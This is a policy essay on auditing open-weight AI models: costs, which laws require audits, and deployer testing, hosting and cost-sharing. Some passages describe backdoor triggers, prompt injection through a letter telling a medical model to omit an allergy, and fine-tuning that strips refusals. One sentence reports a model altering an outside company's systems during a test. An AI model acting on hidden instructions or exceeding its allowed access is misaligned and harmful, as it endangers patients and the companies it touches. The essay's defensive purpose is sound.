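A small university laboratory can commission an audit if it plans early. The university can sign the contract, and the professor in charge can delay the release. The main obstacles are a lack of money and the departure of students, and budgeting for the work in the grant application can solve much of both problems. For a model that is clearly weaker than those already public, a full audit would be poor value, so the laboratory should request $24,000 for an outside review of its tests or exchange reviews with another group. If the model is as capable as the best public ones in biology or hacking, the laboratory should keep the weights private while it seeks funding for an audit.

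A volunteer collective usually can't commission an audit alone, but others can commission one for it. The collective would need a fiscal host or sponsor, release stewards and a private copy of the final model. Most collectives can arrange the stewards and the private copy themselves and get a peer review, which is enough for a weak model. A collective that trains a highly capable model and can't find anyone to pay for an audit should not release it. This is hard on unpaid volunteers, but their model poses the same risk to the public as a company's.

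A publicly funded institute has much less excuse. It has a legal identity, permanent staff and managers who can postpone a release. The larger estimated audit, at $131,200, would equal about 4% of the estimated $3.4 million computing cost of Olmo 3 Think, or about 7% if the auditor's overheads raised the price to $250,000. An institute should therefore pay for a limited audit of its most capable model before release and set aside time to act on the findings. If several institutions share the project, they should agree before training which of them can stop the release. If a government is paying for the model for reasons of national pride, its own testing agency shouldn't be the only auditor.

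## Which developers does the law require to be audited?

Almost no non-commercial developer has a legal duty to commission an audit. Illinois is the only US state that requires AI developers to hire outside safety auditors, and its rule covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. European law can require a university to test a model it gives away, but only if the model is very large or the European Commission singles it out on other grounds, such as its abilities. Most of these rules depend on the amount of computing used to train the model, the developer's revenue, or both.

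### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. A developer needs an audit if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
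- Together with its affiliates, it had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets both conditions, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including whether it has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

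The audits are annual and aren't tied to releases, so a company could put a model's weights online in February and not be audited until October. It must publish a summary of its own risk assessment no later than the release, but nobody outside the company has to check that assessment first. An audit of an open-weight model is most useful before release, when the law doesn't require one.

Few non-commercial developers can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 GPU performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training takes 69 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $174 million at $2.50 an hour. Ai2's whole five-year project to build models for science has $152 million in funding.

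Large private universities could meet the revenue condition, because they take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. The Act doesn't exempt education or research, so a private university that also passed the computing threshold would probably need an audit. State universities are probably outside the Act, which covers only nongovernmental bodies. A volunteer collective with no legal form could count as a developer, because the Act also applies to a "group of persons acting in concert", but it would be unlikely to meet the revenue condition.

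A developer that exceeds the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each model, such as its languages and intended uses, for which an ordinary model card is enough. It must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act's fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

A university that fine-tunes someone else's very large model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, the Act's term for anyone above the computing threshold. The Act counts the computing power used in fine-tuning toward a model's total, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to training with an amount above the threshold, and fine-tuning normally uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

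### New York

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same two thresholds (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The law firm Skadden also lists a threshold of $100 million in computing costs (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the current statute doesn't contain it.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) lists two groups that the law exempts. One is accredited colleges and universities in New York, "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. The other is Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that share a supercomputer, along with its related institute. The exemption doesn't cover universities in other states, independent nonprofits or volunteer groups. It's unclear whether academic research includes releasing a model that anyone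 may use commercially.

New York's exemption doesn't currently affect audits, because the state doesn't require any. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws and finds an audit requirement only in Illinois. Under the exemption, a New York university that trained a very large model would not have to publish a safety plan or report incidents. The exemption would matter more if the state lowered its computing threshold or began requiring audits.

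In New York, California and Illinois, putting weights online counts as deploying a model, because the laws define deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. Giving a private copy to an evaluator does not count, so a developer can have its model tested before release without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

### California

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026 with the same thresholds. Large developers must describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risk, but they don't have to commission an audit.

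Two more laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to use one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Academic institutions and nonprofits can apply to become auditors under this law.

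SB 813 gives developers a small reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can take into account an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case. An early version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have favoured developers who could afford certification.

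From 1 January 2029, the other law, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law too broadly, as a ban on unregistered AI audits in general.

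Most academic and volunteer testing wouldn't require registration because it doesn't check a developer's legal compliance. For example, researchers who download an open-weight model and try to jailbreak it wouldn't have to register, and neither would two university groups that review each other's test plans. But a university team that agreed to check whether a large company had followed its SB 53 safety plan would probably have to register, even if it charged nothing, because the law has no exemption for academic or unpaid auditors.

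A university could manage a registered auditor's paperwork more easily than a volunteer group could. Registered auditors must pay an annual fee, submit a written procedure and keep their records for ten years, far longer than many volunteer projects last. They can't audit their own work or assign an audit to anyone who had a significant role in the audited work as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months. These restrictions would exclude some of the few people who know open-model training well.

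Virginia may follow. Its legislature has asked a state commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for developers of general-purpose models. Article 3 defines a provider as any person, public authority or other body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. The Act's preamble lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and their co-signatories argued in 2023 that uploading a model shouldn't count as placing it on the market.

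Models made solely for scientific research are exempt. A model that anyone can download and build into a product probably isn't solely for research, even if a university trained it.

Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute them. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. A university that bans commercial use as a precaution could therefore have to prepare the technical documentation.

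The relief does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities. The provider must then test the model (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

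The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator for these models, but the EU's Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must have qualified outsiders evaluate a systemic-risk model unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their own assessment. Because there are few evaluators, a small developer might well have to rely on the second exception.

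Small and mid-sized companies that sign the Code can ask the EU's AI Office for help. The EU's size limit for these companies is 750 employees, so a large university probably wouldn't qualify, even if its AI group has only ten people and no budget for evaluators.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider in a joint project is usually the coordinator, although it can be the consortium itself. Partners should therefore agree on a coordinator before training starts, since that institution will probably have to answer to the regulator. A group that fine-tunes an existing model becomes the provider of the new version if the fine-tuning takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original.

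### US federal rules

The US federal government reviews some models before release but doesn't require audits. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of new frontier models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the programme secretive and says it "apparently" excludes open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such models, and a new group called the Little Tech Association.

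MacCarthy considers the review "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse it risk export controls or other penalties. If he is right, the exclusion spares non-commercial developers this pressure, but they also lose a chance to have government experts examine a model while they can still withhold it.

The Great American AI Act, a congressional proposal published in June, would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

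A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. Its audit and transparency-report requirements come from the larger proposal (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Developers' duties under the bill depend on their size, and Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Most non-commercial developers would almost certainly be exempt.

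OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's prospects are still poor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

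### A consortium with a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose three private universities, in Chicago, New York and Amsterdam, train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Amsterdam coordinates the project. They release the weights in 2028, under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose. A common formula estimates the computing:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

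For this model, that is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The American threshold is about 16 times higher.

| Jurisdiction | Must the consortium commission an audit? | Main duties for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No | None under the 2026 Act |
| New York | No | None under the frontier AI law |
| California | No | None under SB 53 |
| European Union | No | Copyright policy and summary of training data |
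| US federal government | No | None, unless Congress passes a new law |

Training on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. Amsterdam would have to notify the Commission and evaluate the model for dangers such as help with weapons. Amsterdam could argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it would need evidence. If it signed the Code of Practice, it would normally also need outside evaluators.

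To reach the Illinois threshold, the consortium would have to train a model of this size on about 240 trillion tokens, which is unrealistic. A model with 375 billion parameters, the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, would need about 44 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token. If the project reached the threshold, the Chicago university's revenue could bring it under the audit requirement. New York's exemption wouldn't exempt the partners in Chicago and Amsterdam from that state's other duties.

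Suppose the consortium had added many virology papers to the original 15 trillion tokens, and the model became unusually good at planning dangerous experiments. The American answers in the table would stay the same, because none of those rules depends on what a model below the threshold can do. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to find out about the problem, and it might do so only after release.

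### Should duties depend on the model or the developer?

The main argument for exempting small developers is cost. A $300,000 audit, the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' price range, would take 0.06% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year but 6% of income for a nonprofit with $5 million. If the law required an audit of every model, many small developers would stop releasing models, including harmless ones that researchers rely on. California's legislators similarly wrote SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

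A developer's income doesn't determine how dangerous its model is. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. Revenue is also a poor measure of resources. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales would be exempt from the Illinois audits, but a large private university that trained the same model would have to be audited.

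Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would base the audit requirement on the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his proposal that a qualified third party should test every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its main models, so it would gain if such rules slowed its open-weight rivals, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

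MacCarthy argues that releasing the weights shouldn't exempt a model from review either. One of his examples is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta that altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version. He sees no reason why releasing the weights should let Meta test that version less thoroughly. The example is persuasive because the developer and its income stay the same and only the form of release changes.

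Reviewing an open-weight model can be useful even though anyone can remove its safeguards. Reviewers can test a copy with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the developer can still keep the weights private if that copy turns out to be dangerous. MacCarthy gives opponents who call safeguard reviews pointless a different reply, which is that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too. That reply is weak because the owner of a closed model can at least watch for abuse and close accounts.

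Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail their review, and says the government could make Hugging Face and the large cloud companies remove them. That would stop most businesses from using a banned model, but not someone who already had a copy and the hardware to run it. He also concedes that the government couldn't enforce a ban on offshore companies without international cooperation, particularly with China. These limits are a good reason to review a model before its release, when refusing permission can still keep it from spreading.

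A law can base duties on the model without using computing power as the measure. A computing threshold is easy to check and lets developers know in advance whether a rule will apply, but it can miss a small model trained on hazardous data. A fixed threshold also misses a growing number of capable models as better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. California will review its definitions every year from 2027, with advice from academics and open-source developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats which companies to cover as a choice the state still has to make.

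Proportionate duties would avoid both a blanket exemption and a blanket audit requirement. EU law already requires regulators to act proportionately, as *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary (no less restrictive measure would work as well), and balanced (its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit).

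A compulsory audit of the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier testing plan would probably fail the second requirement, because tests costing a few hundred dollars showed that the model scored clearly below released models on hazardous biology. An audit would be much easier to justify, even at $131,200, for a model that beat every public model on the same questions. The cheap tests would not settle whether that model was safe to release, and a mistaken release could be permanent.

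Under this approach, a developer's income would affect who pays for the audit, but not whether a dangerous model needs one. Regulators would still have to decide which test results should trigger an audit. Mougán and colleagues point out that regulators have no established method for judging when an evaluation is proportionate, which makes the decision more open to political pressure and more likely to be too strict or too lenient.

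## Can companies audit an open model before they deploy it?

Most of these laws regulate developers. Under another approach, the developer would run cheap tests and publish the results, and every company that earns money from the model would audit its own version before deployment. Such companies are called downstream deployers because they build products or services on a model that someone else released.

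This division works best for harms a product does to its users. It does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download the weights without going through a deployer.

### Why companies are well placed to test

Suppose a university releases a 7-billion-parameter model. A software firm fine-tunes it to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, and sells the product to 20 hospitals. The firm can recover the cost of a $42,000 audit by charging each hospital an extra $2,100. The university can't recover the cost of an audit this way because it gives the model away.

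The firm also knows how hospitals will use the model. Its staff know that a summary must list allergies and doses, that nurses will paste in scanned letters, and which languages the patients speak. The university would have to guess this for every possible use. The firm adds its own safeguards, such as a filter on the model's answers and a rule that a doctor approves each summary, and only a test of the finished product can show how well these safeguards work.

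Because the firm holds the full weights, it can test the underlying model and altered copies of it as well as the finished product.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) divides the work similarly but leaves more of the testing with the developer. Developers have the main responsibility for safety and misuse evaluations, including external ones. Downstream companies support those evaluations and take the lead on safeguards for particular uses. Under this guidance, the university couldn't leave tests of dangerous abilities to the hospital firm.

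The firm's audit is also only partly independent. The firm has no stake in the university's reputation, so it tests the model as an outsider. But it wants to sell the product, so its tests of the product are a self-assessment. A hospital that wants an external audit should ask the firm to hire an independent auditor, who could follow the same steps.

### What the audit would cover

The firm first checks the file's origin by downloading the model from the university's own page and comparing the checksum with the published one. It should choose a file format that stores only numbers, because some older formats can run code on the computer that opens them. It also reads the model card to see which tests the university ran and which it skipped.

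Many companies instead use a version that someone else has compressed or fine-tuned. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several such stages, sometimes in different countries. Each stage gives another person the chance to insert a harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who is responsible. Inexpensive statistical tests can show whether two models share an origin, so the firm could confirm that a compressed file comes from the university's model, but not whether anyone had tampered with it. It is safer for the firm to compress the original itself.

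Hidden behaviours such as backdoors are much harder to check for. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a day would take more than 300,000 years. The firm can look for odd repeated phrases in the training data, if the university published it, and compare the final model's answers with those of earlier checkpoints. It might still miss something, so it should also restrict what the model can do. A model that can read one patient's record and draft a letter, but can't send anything or reach the internet, can do only limited damage if someone triggers a backdoor.

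Next, the firm checks how its own fine-tuning changed the model. Fine-tuning on fifty harmless examples was enough to break one Llama model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss such damage. The firm should put the same requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, including some from its own field, such as a nurse asking how to hide a drug theft. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 5%, it needs about 600 requests for each version. It should also check that the model still discusses overdoses and other grim subjects that doctors have good reason to raise.

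The firm then tests the whole product, with its filters and connections to patient records switched on. Doctors compare 400 summaries with the records, and a security tester attacks the product through every route text can enter. For example, a letter from another clinic might contain a hidden instruction to leave out an allergy. Hidden instructions usually worked on the Abu Dhabi institute's largest model, so the firm should expect some of these attacks to succeed at first.

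The firm needs to keep checking summaries after launch, because the 400 in the audit are a small sample. If the doctors find no dangerous errors in them, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 400, or 0.75%, which would mean 375 dangerous errors a year if the product writes 50,000 summaries. If a doctor then checks 12 randomly chosen summaries a week for 50 weeks and finds no dangerous errors, the combined sample of 1,000 lowers the upper limit to 0.3%, or 150 errors a year. The firm also needs a way for hospital staff to report problems, and an earlier version of the product to fall back on. Unlike the university, the firm can see how hospitals use its product and can withdraw it.

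The audit costs in the table use the same rates as the earlier testing plan for a 7-billion-parameter model, and doctors are paid the specialist rate of $150 an hour.

| Check | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and integrity | 1 day of staff time | $400 |
| Hidden behaviours | 1 week of staff time, 40 GPU-hours | $2,100 |
| Effects of fine-tuning | 1 week of staff time; 3,000 requests, 3 times each, to two versions | $2,184 |
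| Accuracy in normal use | Doctors check 400 summaries at 10 minutes each | $10,000 |
| Product under attack | 2 weeks of a security tester's time; 500 agent tasks, 3 times each | $12,450 |
| Monitoring for a year | 2 hours of a doctor's time a week for 50 weeks | $15,000 |
| Total | | $42,134 |

About 90% of the money pays for doctors and security work, which the university couldn't usefully do in advance because the product doesn't exist yet.

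Partnership on AI's guidance covers what companies should test, but there is little public evidence, and no comparable survey, showing how much of this testing they do. Evidence from ordinary software is indirect, but the EU wrote its recent cybersecurity law for digital products partly because it found widespread vulnerabilities and inconsistent security updates. Companies had the same commercial reasons to test those products as they now have for AI products, so it would be unwise to assume that most deployers audit a model thoroughly without outside pressure.

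### What each party would catch

Suppose the university spends $2,000 on the tests in the earlier plan and the firm carries out the audit above.

| Risk | University's tests before release | Firm's audit and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or hacking | Partly, through proxies and altered copies | Too late to stop the weights spreading |
| Personal details memorised from the original training data | Many of them | Only with access to that data |
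| Safeguards weakened by the firm's fine-tuning | No | Yes, in most cases |
| Wrong doses and missing allergies | No | Common errors |
| Patients' details leaking from the product | No | Through known routes |
| Malicious instructions hidden in letters | Only in general tests | Known methods |
| Worse summaries for some groups of patients | Only general bias | If the sample includes enough of them |
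| Doctors approving summaries without reading them | No | Only if the firm tests for it |
| A backdoor with a secret trigger | Rarely | Rarely |
| A dangerous error in one summary in 10,000 | No | Rarely |
| One flaw that affects many companies' products | Sometimes | Each firm sees only its own cases |

The firm could test whether doctors read the summaries by running a trial with invented patients and deliberate mistakes in the summaries. If doctors catch only half the mistakes, their approval is a much weaker safeguard than the firm assumed, and even thorough testing of the model alone would not reveal this.

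Neither party is likely to find a well-hidden backdoor or a very rare error. Both could also miss a flaw that causes two or three odd summaries at each of 30 companies. Each company might dismiss its own cases as chance, but someone who saw all 30 sets of reports would notice the pattern.

If the university's proxy tests for weapons abilities miss something dangerous, there is no second check to catch it. The hospital firm has no reason to look for it, because its customers will never ask for help making a virus.

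### Misuse without a deployer

People who want to misuse an open model don't have to remove its safeguards themselves. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss have already appeared with the safeguards removed. Someone planning a crime can download one as easily as a company can download the original, and a company's audit doesn't prevent that.

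*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) distinguishes reckless use from malicious use. Reckless use results from misguided or uninformed actions, such as launching a medical product without checking its doses. Product-safety rules can prevent much of that, and a deployer's audit is a product-safety measure. The researchers suggest that malicious use may also need public-safety measures, such as biosecurity rules. For example, Petropoulos and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests more rigorously. This screening works whichever model the customer used, but it has to be in place before a dangerous model is public.

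Deployer audits therefore don't justify skipping tests of dangerous abilities, though they are a much better reason for a developer to skip tests for particular products. A university with $2,000, for example, doesn't need to check whether its model can write discharge summaries, as long as it says clearly that it hasn't.

### Repeated work, private findings and small companies

If 30 companies each commissioned the limited audit of a 7-billion-parameter model, priced earlier at $61,300, they would spend $1.84 million in total to get much the same answers. Sharing one audit would cost each of them about $2,040. In the hospital firm's product audit, only the checks for origin and hidden behaviours, which cost $2,500, would be similar for every company using the same file. Companies should therefore share tests of the underlying model, but testing their own products separately wastes much less.

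Companies may also keep their findings to themselves. A firm that finds a flaw has paid for information that would help its competitors, and publishing that information might attract lawsuits or attackers. Thirty companies could each find and work around the same weakness without telling the university, which would then repeat the weakness in its next model.

The university may expect the companies to test the model, while the companies trust the university's model card. Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that complex supply chains can lead to responsibility "falling through the cracks". A model card that lists the tests the university skipped would help prevent this.

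Some deployers also struggle to pay for audits. The hospital audit would cost less than 1% of annual revenue at a firm that takes in $5 million, but 14% at a start-up that takes in $300,000. Partnership on AI acknowledges that safeguards for a particular use can strain smaller organisations. A start-up can cut the cost by offering a simpler product. If its software accepts only text typed by hospital staff, the security tester no longer has to try attacks through letters from outside the hospital. But a start-up that can't afford to have doctors check a few hundred summaries shouldn't sell the product to hospitals.

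### What European law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include some medical products and software for choosing job applicants. If a software firm sold such a medical product to a hospital, the firm would be the "provider" and the hospital would be the "deployer". The hospital would have to follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. The firm would have to assess the product before selling it, and for many high-risk uses the law lets a company do this itself.

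A company can also take on a provider's duties for someone else's system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the Act's supply-chain rules as amended in 2026, lists three ways this can happen: the company puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give the company technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A university that released a finished chatbot could therefore avoid these duties with a sentence in the model card, leaving the company to discover the failures itself.

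Another rule requires the supplier of a model or other component in a high-risk product to agree in writing with the product's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so a university that gives such a model away may have to make these agreements.

It is hard to see how this would work, because the university may not know the hospital firm exists. The university could perhaps publish one standard agreement alongside the weights. Longer supply chains make this harder. For example, a volunteer might compress the university's model, a research group might fine-tune the compressed version on medical papers, and a cloud company might host the result for the firm. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a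 Brussels research centre, notes that real AI supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

The closest legal precedent for the proposal is a cybersecurity law, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It requires manufacturers of digital products to exercise due diligence over the components they use, including non-commercial open-source software. Depending on the risk, a manufacturer might check whether a component gets regular security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities or run extra tests. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability must tell the component's maintainers, address the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written.

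The law places these duties on the company that sells the product. A nonprofit that gives away open-source software generally doesn't count as a manufacturer if it spends all its surplus on its nonprofit aims. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, gives the example of a company that builds machines running Linux. That company has to exercise due diligence over Linux, even though volunteers and other companies wrote it.

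Nobody knows yet how well this will work. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but most of the other obligations don't start until 11 December 2027. Manufacturers now have 24 hours to give the authorities a first warning after learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

The Act would also leave much of the hospital example uncovered. It deals with cybersecurity, so it might apply to a letter that hijacks the model but not to a wrong dose that the model produces without an attack. It excludes medical devices, which have their own cybersecurity rules, and the discharge software may well count as one. Its definition of open-source software refers to source code, so it is unclear whether a model released as weights alone would qualify.

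Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. The hospital firm could send the university examples of a failure, but the university might need to retrain the model. Other companies would then have to repeat their fine-tuning and tests before switching to the new version.

Even so, the duty to report problems to the maintainer would be worth copying. Reporting a failure takes a company very little work once it has found one. The university could warn other users straight away, even if it couldn't fix the model until the next version.

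### Access before release

Companies could run some of their tests earlier if the developer released the model in stages. Partnership on AI suggests offering a model through an API first and publishing the weights later. The university might give ten companies API access for eight weeks. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, running the model would cost about $3,400 for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, or about $13,400 for a 70-billion-parameter model on four. If the hospital firm found that the model often confused two drugs, the university could fix the problem before thousands of people had copies.

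An ordinary API wouldn't let the firm study the model's internals or check what fine-tuning does to it. The university could add a service that fine-tunes the model on a company's data without handing over the weights. The service would also show how outsiders are likely to change the model. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who wants a realistic picture of those changes would place few restrictions on the data users can submit.

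Sending the weights to companies under a confidentiality agreement allows fuller tests but risks a leak. If each of 20 companies had a 1% chance of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. The university should therefore run its own tests for dangerous abilities first, then give the weights to one or two companies at most.

Researchers are working on ways to share a model without giving all of it away. In a split deployment, a company runs part of the model on its own machines and the developer keeps the rest on a server. This slows the model down because the two parts have to keep exchanging data. Attackers can also often reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. Another method encrypts the model so that it works only with inputs the developer has processed, but current versions are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a hundredth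 the size of the university's. For now, an API is the only realistic choice for most small teams.

A more basic weakness of early access is that companies test for their own purposes. Ten companies planning medical, legal and customer-service products might find many faults without ever asking the model about toxins. They also want the model to be released, since they have already put work into it. The university should treat their results as early product tests, and make its own decision about weapons and hacking risks before it gives the companies anything they could leak.

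### Sharing results and costs

The Cyber Resilience Act offers a way to share the cost of checking open-source software. It allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestations, which are formal statements that a component meets certain requirements. The developer doesn't have to pay, because companies that use the component, other users and public authorities can start or finance an attestation. Manufacturers can then rely on it in their own due diligence.

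Supporters expect this to help open-source projects as well as manufacturers. In *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026), a group of open-source organisations says that recognised attestations could reduce the overall compliance burden and bring projects long-term funding. The scheme's details were not yet available in April 2026, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Joint Statement*.

Others worry about who will do the work. Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that some forms of self-attestation may upset the balance the law was meant to strike. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, wants participation to remain strictly voluntary for projects and opposes shifting legal liability onto them.

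The same dispute could easily arise over AI models. If hospitals began to demand a certificate for every underlying model, software firms might press the university to sign one, and the university would be making a promise it couldn't keep on the basis of $2,000 worth of tests. A shared audit should therefore describe what the auditor tested and found, and leave each company responsible for deciding whether that is enough for its product.

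Thirty companies can't easily agree to share the cost of an audit before a model is released, because most of them don't yet know that they will use it. A standing fund would avoid this problem. If 100 companies that build on open models each paid $2,500 a year, the fund could pay for about four limited audits of small models, or nearly two of 70-billion-parameter models. It could choose the unreleased models that look most capable in biology or hacking, and pay for tests that no single deployer has a reason to run.

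Companies that didn't help pay for audits would still benefit from the published results, which may discourage others from paying. Hosting and cloud companies could collect the money more reliably through a small charge on commercial use of open models. Companies that fund an audit should have no say over its conclusions, because they may already have built products on the model and have an interest in a favorable result.

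Sharing results costs less than sharing audits. A company could publish its findings about the underlying model, such as a drop in refusals after fine-tuning, without revealing customers' data or product details. Partnership on AI also suggests that companies contribute anonymised reports to shared databases of AI incidents. These reports would help reveal a flaw that causes only two or three odd summaries at each company, if every report names the exact model version.

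### Checks by hosts and cloud providers

Nearly everyone who uses an open-weight model gets it from a hosting site, so a site such as Hugging Face can reach far more deployers than a university can. Partnership on AI suggests that, for models that meet certain criteria, hosts could review the documentation before allowing the upload. They would check that it is complete, warns of known risks and includes evidence of suitable tests. The nonprofit cautions that reviews could slow down projects that publish new versions often, and might make a neutral host more like a publisher.

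Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, so spending half an hour reviewing each one manually would take more than 100,000 hours. Automated tests are more practical. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge costs a dollar or two for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a host such as Hugging Face could test 1,000 models of that size for about $2,000 and publish the scores. Companies comparing models could trust these scores more than developers' own figures. The host could also run the test before making a model public and alert the developer to a worrying score.

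Casper and colleagues report that large hosting sites can struggle to find and remove models that break even their existing policies. Partnership on AI notes that hosts have more control over people who upload models, who need an account, than over those who download them. But a developer whose model fails a host's check can publish it elsewhere. Hosts also face little legal pressure, since the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't count merely hosting open-source software as putting it on the market.

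Cloud providers can do more when they run the model themselves, especially if it is large. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek v3 locally required $256,000 of GPUs, so most people who want to use a model of that size have to rent. This protection shrinks as small models, which people can run without a provider, become capable of what only large ones could do before.

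Monitoring by a cloud provider also conflicts with privacy. A hospital may run its discharge software on its own machines so that no outside company can read patients' records. The cloud provider then sees nothing, and the software firm and the hospital have to do all the monitoring themselves.
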